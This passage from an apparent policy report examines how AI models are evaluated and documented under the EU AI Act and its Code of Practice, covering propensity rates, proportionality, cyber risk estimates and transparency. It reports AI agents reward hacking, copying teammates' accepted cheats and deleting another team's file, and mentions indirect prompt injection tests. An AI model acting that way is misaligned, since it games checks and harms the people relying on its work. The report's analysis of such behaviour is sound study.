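where p_s is the share of runs in scenario s in which the agent cheats, and w_s is the weight of that scenario. Gray Swan weights all 25 equally. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets a rate of 4%. So does an agent that cheats in 4% of the runs in every scenario. A company whose work never resembles the one bad scenario would be safer with the first agent, while a company whose work always resembles it could hardly use that agent at all.

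The figure also depends on what counts as cheating, so a stricter or looser judge would have reported a different rate for the same behaviour. Gray Swan includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Most people would object to that, but they could disagree about whether it was cheating or carelessness. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case that is harder to classify, in which agents tried to read answers to a programming contest that were not there. METR counted this as cheating because the agents seemed to have learned the habit in training.

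A model's behavior can also depend on the other agents it works with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. The experiments were designed to make cheating spread, so they don't measure how common it is in ordinary teams, but they show that a rate measured on single agents can't safely be applied to a group.

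A low rate in one test also doesn't guarantee good results in another. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Even a very low rate matters at scale. If 0.8% held in actual use, a company that gave its agents 100,000 tasks a day would have 800 cases of cheating a day. The rate also doesn't distinguish trivial cases from serious ones.

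For the Code's purposes, a propensity figure is therefore most useful when reported with its scenarios, weights and definition. The Code requires providers to define measurable levels of risk in terms of capabilities and lets them add propensities if they choose. Putting capabilities first is sensible because a model that can't build a weapon is safe in that respect whatever its inclinations, while a capable model with good inclinations may behave differently in a situation that nobody tested.

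### How much testing the law may demand

Better evidence costs more, and EU law limits how much of it a regulator can demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle of proportionality to model evaluations. Several of its authors work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity. To be proportionate, a required evaluation must pass three tests.

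An evaluation that a regulator requires must be suitable, meaning it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest judging suitability by whether the evaluation is realistic, sensitive to differences in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. The evaluation must also be necessary, so the regulator can't insist on it if a less burdensome one would be at least as informative. Its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. The burden includes money, staff time and intrusion, such as when testers need access to sensitive parts of a model.

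The paper compares three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software.

| Test | What the model faces | What the result shows | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Artificial flaws, with the relevant pieces of code pointed out | Failure is informative; success is only a weak sign of risk | Low |
| BountyBench | A wider range of tasks, closer to the work of security experts | Where in an attack the model fails | Higher, with several systems to set up |
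| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws | The most realistic and statistically reliable result of the three | Apparently the highest |

Each of the three tests can be necessary, because neither of the others provides the same information at a lower cost. The regulator couldn't lawfully require a fourth test that cost as much as CyberGym but was no more informative than BountyBench. To choose among the three, the regulator has to weigh the information each test provides against its cost. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the cheap test and moving to the expensive ones only if the model passes, the result is unclear or there are other signs of higher risk. A large company can also bear a greater burden than a small one, and a provider can't count a burden it has brought on itself.

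There is no agreed measure of how informative an evaluation is. BountyBench may be more informative about one aspect of the risk and CyberGym about another, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters. Courts leave regulators some discretion in such complex technical assessments. The precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, favours further testing while the risk estimate is uncertain.

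Starting with the cheaper test also works only if the elicitation was good. Suppose a model solves 3 of 100 tasks on HonestCyberEval, and its provider argues that further testing would be disproportionate. If the model seriously attempted all 100, the provider has a strong case, because a model that can't exploit a flaw when shown where it is is unlikely to find one by itself. But if the model refused 60 of the tasks, the result is weak evidence of its ability. The AI Office could then justifiably ask for the same test on a version without safeguards, which would cost far less than running CyberGym and might make CyberGym unnecessary.

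## Systemic risk

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess how much harm their models could cause. Thorough testing shows what a model can do and how it tends to behave, but it can't determine the extent of the potential harm on its own.

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A risk is systemic if it is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products that others build on the model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act doesn't specify how large an impact must be to count as significant.

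Systemic risks must be linked to high-impact capabilities, which excludes some serious harms. If a new model writes convincing scam emails, but dozens of older, weaker models write them equally well, the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, even if the emails cost people a great deal of money. The risk would qualify as systemic if the new model could break into a well-defended company network by itself and no older model could.

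The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter relied on this link. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote it for only about 5 to 15 providers and suggest that the Commission make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

### Why the same model can be more or less risky

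Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software. If its provider offers it only to 200 vetted security firms, few criminals will be able to use it. If the provider publishes the model for anyone to download, criminals can copy it, remove its safeguards and build it into their own tools. The model and its test scores are the same in both cases.

The risk also depends on other people's defences. A release may do little harm if software companies use the model to repair flaws before criminals find them. But a hospital that takes months to install a repair stays exposed. The Code therefore lists many sources of risk other than the model's abilities, including the release strategy, the number of users, how easily someone can remove the safeguards, and the balance between attackers and defenders.

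Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the effect of access as a multiplier:

added harm under a release condition = s × added harm under public access

The multiplier s is 1 for access through a public programming interface, lower for vetted access, and can be higher for a downloadable AI model. Using a single multiplier is a simplification, because vetting may stop amateurs but not a foreign intelligence service that applies through a front company, so s can differ between types of attack in the fuller version of the risk model.

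### The Code's procedure

A provider that follows the Code first writes a framework setting out its methods and limits, and must finalise it at least two weeks before the release. The full risk assessment then has four steps.

| Step | What the provider does | What the Code leaves to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Lists the systemic risks that the model could pose and writes scenarios for each | Which risks to add to the four compulsory ones, and how detailed the scenarios should be |
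| Analyse | Gathers outside information, evaluates the model, traces how harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity | The choice of methods, if they are state of the art, and whether the estimate is a word or a number |
| Compare | Compares each risk with tiers defined in advance, allowing a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable |
| Decide | Proceeds only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable | Which safeguards or restrictions to use if they are not |

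Every provider must consider four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, for example because a model makes it much easier to develop a weapon.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- Harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

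The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents, threats to privacy or a concentration of power. Under the Code, a risk is more likely to be systemic if, for example, the harm could spread faster than anyone can respond or be hard to reverse.

In the analysis, the provider combines evaluations of the model with information that doesn't depend on it, such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts. Risk modelling connects the two by describing how the model could lead to the harm. The resulting estimate can be as simple as "moderate" or as specific as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros.

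The Code is stricter about tiers. They must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. The provider must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. For risks other than the four compulsory ones, a provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The Code doesn't supply the tiers, but METR (2025) has published a template that developers can adapt. In its example, a model reaches the unacceptable tier for cyber offence if it can autonomously carry out attacks of a certain sophistication.

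Providers therefore decide for themselves how much risk to accept, but CSET points out that tiers fixed in advance stop them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. A provider can still change its framework between releases if it records how and why. It must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, so the Office can see whether the limits have been loosened.

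Companies' own safety policies can differ widely on such choices. Anterola and colleagues compared the policies in force in early 2026. OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The same model could therefore cross one of OpenAI's thresholds but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic postponed setting a cyber threshold in one version of its policy and dropped the category in the next. A provider that follows the Code can't omit cyber offence, because it is one of the four compulsory risks.

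If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This requirement applies to developing and using a model as well as to selling it. Someone in the company must have the authority to stop a release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how providers should assign these responsibilities. The Code distinguishes between overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Separating ownership from assurance makes sense because a team that wants to release its model is poorly placed to judge the danger alone.

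### An estimate and its errors

An invented example shows how a provider could quantify a cyber risk. Suppose criminals make 100 serious attempts a year to shut down hospital networks, each with a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack causes €50 million of damage. A new model raises the chance of success to 2%.

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

without the model: 100 × 0.01 × €50 million = €50 million a year

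with the model: 100 × 0.02 × €50 million = €100 million a year

The model adds €50 million of expected harm a year. If it also attracted new criminals and doubled the number of attempts, total expected harm would be €200 million and the added harm €150 million. If hospitals used the model to improve their defences and brought the success rate back to 1%, with attempts still at 100, the added harm would be zero.

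An attack usually succeeds only if the attacker completes every step in a chain. If there are five steps, and the attacker has a 40% chance of completing each one after completing those before it, about 1% of attempts succeed (0.4^5). A model that makes each step only slightly easier, raising each chance to 46%, would double the success rate to about 2%.

All three factors in the estimate are hard to measure. Suppose the true value of each could be as low as a third of the provider's figure or as high as three times it.

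| | Each factor three times lower | Estimate | Each factor three times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 33 | 100 | 300 |
| Rise in the success rate | 0.33 points | 1 point | 3 points |
| Harm per success | €17 million | €50 million | €150 million |
| Added expected harm a year | €1.9 million | €50 million | €1,350 million |

Because the three factors are multiplied, if each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times too high or too low. The highest possible estimate is therefore 27 × 27 = 729 times the lowest.

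Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, since an overestimate of one factor may offset an underestimate of another. If each factor has a 90% chance of being within three times its estimate, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 90% chance of being within 3^√3, or 6.7, times its estimate, a range from about €7 million to €335 million. But the errors are often related. An analyst who overrates the model's hacking skill will probably overestimate both how many criminals it attracts and how often they succeed.

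An expected value also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. One extra successful €50 million attack a year has the same expected harm as a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a €50 billion disaster. Society may recover easily from the first but not the second, so a provider should report the worst plausible outcomes as well as the average.

### What published risk models have found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt at such estimates. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state hackers. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success.

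To connect these factors to what an AI model can do, the researchers took tasks of increasing difficulty from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked how each factor would change if criminals had an AI that could solve them. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, then discussed their answers and estimated again. The researchers also used a language model to simulate five different experts for all nine scenarios. A computer then drew many random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to obtain a range for the total.

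The AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing. In some scenarios it mainly attracted more attackers, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts' stated reason was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall is probably an artefact, because Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' estimates often left out unlikely but very large losses. For example, suppose the damage without AI is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 12, for an average of 5. If an estimator expects damage of 2 to 4 with AI, the average falls to 3, even though the middle value rises from 2 to 3.

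The human and simulated experts agreed fairly well on probabilities, with an average difference of less than 6%. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The results for the other eight scenarios, which rest on simulated experts alone, may therefore be too low. The humans also made mistakes. For example, one apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a figure a third as large.

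Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also out of date. The best model in their study solved 55% of Cybench, and by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had excluded that benchmark because it was saturated at about 93%.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, which they treat as a lower bound because many victims never report the crime.

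They then ask how far a provider would have to restrict a model that can sometimes complete a whole network attack. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public interface would give them, which implies added harm of about $67 billion a year under public access. The result is proportional to the starting figure, so readers can calculate the rest of the range.

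| Assumed damage without AI, per year | Added harm under public access | Access that keeps added harm below $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13 billion | 7.5% |
| $500 billion | $67 billion | 1.5% |
| $1,000 billion | $133 billion | 0.75% |

Unrestricted public access exceeds the limit in every row, whatever the starting figure. But the starting figure affects whether vetted access is safe enough. A vetting scheme that reduced attackers' access to 3% would pass in the first row and fail in the other two.

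The table still understates the uncertainty, because it varies only one input. The number of attacks, their success rates and the effects of restricted access are the authors' own assumptions. The $1 billion limit is also an imperfect comparison. It comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of attacks.

Cybercrime is the easiest of the four compulsory risks to estimate, since attacks are frequent and the damage is mostly financial. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to the nine cyber models, is meant to work for all four but relies on expert judgement because historical data are scarce. Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too limited for a defensible estimate.

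### What public benchmarks cover

A risk estimate also needs evidence about the relevant abilities, and the best-known public benchmarks provide little of it. In Bench-2-CoP, Prandi and colleagues compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the 13 capabilities and nine propensities listed in a draft of the Code. The final version lists one more of each.

Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. The researchers compared three language models' labels with the experts' and used the model that agreed most to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

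| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
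| Automating AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues also grouped these results by the Code's four compulsory risks. They estimated that 88.2% of the questions covered harmful manipulation, 1.7% covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% covered cyber offence and 0.4% covered loss of control.

The figure for manipulation is much too high. It includes every question on which a model might make something up, including most of the exam questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark that supplies 59% of the collection. Factual errors, such as getting a historical date wrong, are not manipulation. The researchers also counted some questions more than once, because they added up the categories even though a question can belong to several.

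The low figures are more convincing, though the validation barely tests them. If only 17 of 194,955 questions concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, a sample of 597 will probably contain none, so the experts couldn't check how well the language model recognises them. But the model is unlikely to have missed many questions about evading oversight, because the benchmarks test school subjects, common sense and social bias.

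Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that leading developers commonly report, plus one newer set of expert questions, and left out specialised ones such as Cybench. Developers also commission confidential tests. The study therefore doesn't show that tests of the dangerous capabilities are missing altogether, but a provider can't meet the Code by reporting the usual benchmark scores, however many questions the benchmarks contain.

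### Two triggers for the upper tier

Better safety benchmarks could also help to decide which models belong in the Act's upper tier. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) proposes two triggers: a model's general capability and its performance on safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behaviour or for help with dangerous tasks. Vanschoren argues that high capability doesn't always mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still be dangerous.

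Testing every model for every danger would be expensive, so Vanschoren suggests two stages. The first would give all general-purpose models cheap capability tests and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. The second would apply more demanding safety tests only to models that exceed a capability threshold, show a warning sign or are intended for a sensitive field such as medicine.

The proposal doesn't fully explain how the capability and safety triggers combine. If a model had to meet both, a very capable model that behaved well in tests would escape the extra duties, even though someone might later remove its safeguards. This would also conflict with Article 51, which makes high-impact capabilities sufficient. If either trigger were enough, the safety benchmarks could catch a weaker model that gives dangerous help. That fits the study's argument better but is hard to reconcile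 with the Act's definition of systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission may consider evaluations of all kinds when it designates a model, so safety results could support a designation more easily than they could replace the capability test.

Vanschoren describes tests for cyber risks as fairly mature, but tests for manipulation and loss of control as early-stage. One measure he lists for loss of control is the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by itself. This shows how much an agent could do without supervision, but not whether it would resist being shut down. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks often rank models inconsistently, which is another reason not to let one such score decide a model's legal status.

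### Numbers or tiers?

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that a capability tier doesn't measure risk. It can show that a model has become good enough at hacking to need safeguards, but not how much the safeguards reduce the danger or whether they are sufficient. Tiers for single capabilities can also miss combinations. A model that is only fairly good at hacking may be dangerous if it is also very good at persuading employees to reveal their passwords. Numerical estimates also make disagreements easier to see, since two experts may both call a risk "high" when one means €50 million a year and the other €5 billion. Murray and colleagues point to nuclear power and aviation, which moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment.

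Those industries had much better data on failures than AI developers have on attacks. With the ranges in the hospital example, a provider could defend any figure from €2 million to €1,350 million, so one that wanted to release its model could choose inputs that keep the result below its limit. An inspector would struggle to prove the figure wrong, because nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without the model. A capability test is easier to repeat than such an estimate. Some harms, such as a manipulated election, also have no sensible price, and an estimate in euros would depend more on the analyst's assumptions than on the model.

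Anterola and colleagues accept much of this argument, even though they built a numerical model. Their lowest proposed cyber threshold is a simple capability test in which an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No earlier model had completed it, but in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. A success rate above zero would trigger stronger safeguards, and this threshold would stand even if the damage estimates changed.

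To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, the authors count the threshold as crossed only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 40. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts, which the authors do want fixed in advance, along with the computing budget. Requiring a lower bound of, say, 2% would give better protection against chance.

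Tiers also depend on an estimate of harm, even if nobody writes it down. A provider that treats the ability to complete the 32 steps as unacceptable must believe that such a model could do serious damage. Google DeepMind's threshold makes this explicit, because applying it requires estimating the additional harm.

A measurable tier is currently better for deciding when a provider must act. Numerical estimates are more useful for comparing safeguards, because many of their errors cancel out. If vetting customers prevents 80% of the attempts that a model would otherwise assist, it removes 80% of the added harm, whether that was €2 million or €1,350 million. This holds only if the attackers it stops are typical, and the reduction will be smaller if the remaining 20% of attempts come from the most skilled attackers.

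An estimate can also show that a tier is in the wrong place. Suppose a provider's only unacceptable tier covers models that can attack a company without human help. Its new model can't do that, but it helps so many amateurs with simple attacks that even a cautious estimate of the added damage is in the billions. The model is below the tier, but the provider can't simply release it, because the Code also requires the provider to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

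## Technical documentation

An inspector checking a hiring tool or a language model usually sees the record of a test rather than the test itself. If the record gives only a score, the inspector has to trust the provider that the score is right.

Article 11 of the AI Act (as reproduced by Osborne Clarke) requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before sale, keep it up to date and use it to show that the system meets the requirements. Annex IV lists the contents, which include test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible.

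The word "all" matters because a provider that reports only its best test can pass by luck. If a CV-screening tool needs 75% recall to pass but its true recall is only 70%, it has about a 16% chance of inviting at least 75 of 100 suitable applicants in one test. Over five tests on different applicants, its chance of passing at least once is 59%. The duty to keep logs makes it harder to hide failed tests.

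### Who writes each file and who may read it

The table compares the files that the Act requires with the two that the Code of Practice adds.

| File | What it records about tests | Who may see it | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV file (high-risk systems) | Procedures, data, metrics and why they are suitable, possible discriminatory effects, logs and reports | National authorities on request; a notified body where one is involved | Always current; kept for 10 years |
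| Instructions for use (high-risk systems) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may reduce them | Deployers | With the Annex IV file, which includes them |
| Annex XI, section 1 (all general-purpose models) | Test data; also training compute and energy use | AI Office and national authorities on request | Always current |
| Annex XI, section 2 (models with systemic risk) | Evaluation methods, criteria, metrics and results; adversarial testing | AI Office and national authorities on request | Always current |
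| Annex XII (all general-purpose models) | Type and origin of test data, but no results | Companies that build on the model | Always current |
| Model Documentation Form (Code) | The same topics as Annex XI, section 1, and Annex XII | Depends on the field | After relevant changes; old versions kept until 10 years after release |
| Safety and Security Model Report (Code, models with systemic risk) | All relevant results, how the provider obtained them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation | AI Office | When the case for accepting the risks weakens; normally every six months for the provider's most capable models |

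Only the Model Report goes to a regulator automatically. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the AI Office receives it by the time of release, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. A provider acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

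The Model Documentation Form, in the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), sets how much detail each reader gets. The AI Office can see training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 operations, while national authorities see only the order of magnitude and companies that build on the model don't get the figure at all.

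The fillable *Model Documentation Form* has no field for evaluation results. Article 53, reproduced on Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* page, requires all providers to include these results in their documentation unless the open-source exemption applies. On a plain reading, the provider of a smaller model could complete every field and still not comply with the article. For models with systemic risk, the Code's safety chapter fills this gap.

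A company that builds a hiring tool on a language model therefore receives no test results under Annex XII and may have to ask for them. A provider that follows the Code must normally answer within 14 days if the company needs the results to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, subject to trade secret protection.

### What a test record needs

Under the Code, an evaluation is reproducible if the same data, code, methods and conditions give consistent results, so that other people can check or improve on it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, breaks this down into 28 criteria, most of which would also suit other tests.

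A bad record for the CV-screening tool might read: "Extensive tests on representative data show an accuracy of 80%, well above our threshold." A good one would contain these details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Tool 3.2, with the exact version of the language model inside it |
| Data | 1,000 applications for nursing jobs in Austria and Germany, none used in training; two recruiters judged 100 applicants suitable |
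| Prompts and tools | Full prompt and settings attached; no internet access |
| Scoring rule | Recall: the share of suitable applicants whom the tool invites in at least three of five runs |
| Number of runs | Five per application |
| Result | 80 of 100; pass mark of 75%, set before the test |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval from 72% to 88% |
| Known gaps | Only 12 suitable applicants were over 50, and the tool invited 6 of them; no data from other countries |

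With the data and software, another team could repeat this test. An inspector can also challenge the result, because the interval extends below the pass mark and recall was 50% for the over-50s (6 of 12) but 84% for everyone else (74 of 88). Twelve over-50s are too few to establish a rate, but the difference is large enough to justify asking for a bigger sample. The employer might never learn of the difference, because the instructions for use have to cover performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

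Small details of how a test is run can change what its results mean. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test in OpenAI's report on its o3 model. In a format with one correct choice per question, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later required models to identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden an improvement. OpenAI named the format but did not mention its possible effect on the comparison.

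### Energy use as a worked example

Energy has an agreed unit, so it should be one of the easiest properties to document. Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to record "known or estimated" energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computational resources used. Annex IV requires documentation for high-risk systems to cover computational resources, but doesn't require it to cover energy.

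The form divides energy use into training and inference, which is the running of the finished model. For training, the provider reports megawatt-hours (MWh) to two significant figures. It can meter the electricity during the run or estimate it:

energy = number of chips × average power per chip × hours × overhead

The overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. If 10,000 chips run for 60 days, or 1,440 hours, the total is 14.4 million chip-hours. The result depends on what the provider includes.

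| What the figure covers | Assumption | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 0.7 kW each | 10,080 MWh |
| Chips and the rest of the servers | 1 kW per chip | 14,400 MWh |
| Cooling and other overhead as well | 1.2 times as much | 17,280 MWh |
| Failed runs and experiments as well | Half as much again | 25,920 MWh |

The highest of the four figures for the same model is 2.6 times the lowest. The form requires the provider to explain its method but does not specify which of these items to include.

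A provider that knows only the training compute can estimate the energy used in training by dividing the compute by the number of operations per joule. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and draws 1 kW, including its share of the server's power, it performs 4 × 10^11 operations per joule. Training a model with 2.07 × 10^25 operations then takes 5.2 × 10^13 joules, or 14,400 MWh, as in the second row. If the chips worked at half that speed while drawing the same power, the actual energy use would be twice as high.

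A provider may also enter "N/A" for training energy on the form if a chip or cloud supplier withholds critical information, but the provider should specify what is missing. This answer should be rare, since a rough estimate requires little more than the compute and the type of chip.

For inference, the form requires the amount of computation instead of energy, because energy use also depends on the hardware and other things outside the model. The provider chooses the task, for example generating 100,000 tokens. Measuring computation for a fixed number of tokens makes a model that reasons at length look as efficient as one that answers at once. If both use the same computation per token, but one writes 5,000 tokens per answer and the other 200, the first needs about 25 times as much computation per answer.

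*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) points to independent projects that already measure inference energy on standard tasks. This is much easier for openly available models than for proprietary ones, whose providers control the information needed to check an energy figure.

Voluntary figures are also hard to compare because they cover different activities and use different accounting methods. Google publishes energy use per prompt for its Gemini apps but leaves out training emissions, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026). Meta reports training emissions for Llama 3.3 as 11,390 tonnes of CO2 equivalent by one method and effectively zero by another. The first method reflects the electricity supply where the training took place, and the second gives Meta credit for buying renewable electricity. Annex XI avoids this difference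 between accounting methods by requiring energy figures instead of emissions.

Outsiders can only roughly estimate what developers leave out of their documentation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that fewer than 0.2% of the more than two million models on the Hugging Face platform disclosed any environmental footprint. Its emissions estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed values for about 74% of 292 models. Some of the remaining error may come from the disclosures, since the study found wrong and inconsistent values among them.

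Article 53(5) lets the Commission prescribe how to measure or calculate compute and energy, so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Until it does, providers describe their own methods. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has consulted developers, deployers and suppliers on a measurement framework and a possible energy and emissions label. A useful method would need to specify which rows of the table above count and set a common task for inference.

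### How complete published reports are

The files that regulators receive are confidential, so researchers study what companies publish. Most of this research covers 2025, before the AI Office could enforce the rules.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 41. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since changed many indicators and added companies, so the two averages are not fully comparable. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the energy used for their final training run. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

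*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) produced a very different result for xAI. It used language models to score the public documentation of 50 models, giving safety information the most weight. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The two studies looked at different xAI models, but their criteria probably explain much of the difference between xAI's scores. Wan and colleagues also count information about training data, compute, and how people use the model, which companies often keep secret. A transparency score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what it counts.

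Mamirov and colleagues examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face models and found 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. A common form would help even if it didn't make companies disclose more.

Reed and colleagues examined more closely whether readers can judge individual tests. They compared reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave a sample test question, fully described its elicitation or stated what result would have disproved its conclusions. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed, so typical reports would probably do worse. All three predate STREAM.

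Other gaps concern information the law now requires. Annex IV requires providers to document trade-offs between technical solutions, but *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found no discussion of trade-offs in the model cards it studied, which are short public descriptions of models. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most published system cards concentrate on the model and leave out the controls around it, such as logging and access rights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods.

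### Confidentiality and publication

The Act protects trade secrets in documentation that authorities obtain. A provider that follows the Code publishes a summary of its Model Report only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial and security details.

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Detailed test questions about biological weapons could help an attacker, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models. Competitors could also copy a training method from a full description. Wan and colleagues mention copyright lawsuits as another reason companies conceal their data sources, but this is a weaker justification.

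The case for publishing this documentation is that regulators can't be experts in everything. Reed and colleagues point out that developers sometimes test under severe time pressure before release, and that a wider group of reviewers could find mistakes and improve the methods. Customers also need comparable information, and Wan and colleagues' results suggest that market pressure alone doesn't make companies provide it.

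The reasons for disclosure and for secrecy mostly apply to different parts of a record. A provider can publish the number of runs, the scoring rule and the confidence interval without revealing a dangerous test question or a training method. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example question with any hazardous details removed. If even that would be unsafe, an independent expert could confirm what the provider leaves out.

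Developers sometimes omit information that isn't secret. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published research. The model outperformed the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

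## Technical standards and the presumption of conformity

An inspector can see from a good test record what a provider measured, but still has to decide whether the result is good enough. EU product law normally leaves much of that decision to harmonised standards. These are technical standards that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. As of December 2026, the AI Act has only one, which covers how a company manages its work and contains no pass mark for accuracy, robustness or bias.

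### From a request to the Official Journal

The EU has made product law in this way since 1985, as the European Commission explains in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI, two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing the standards. In 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, whose experts join through national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN.

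A standard passes through five stages:

1. The Commission sends a request that lists the subjects. CEN and CENELEC may accept or refuse it.
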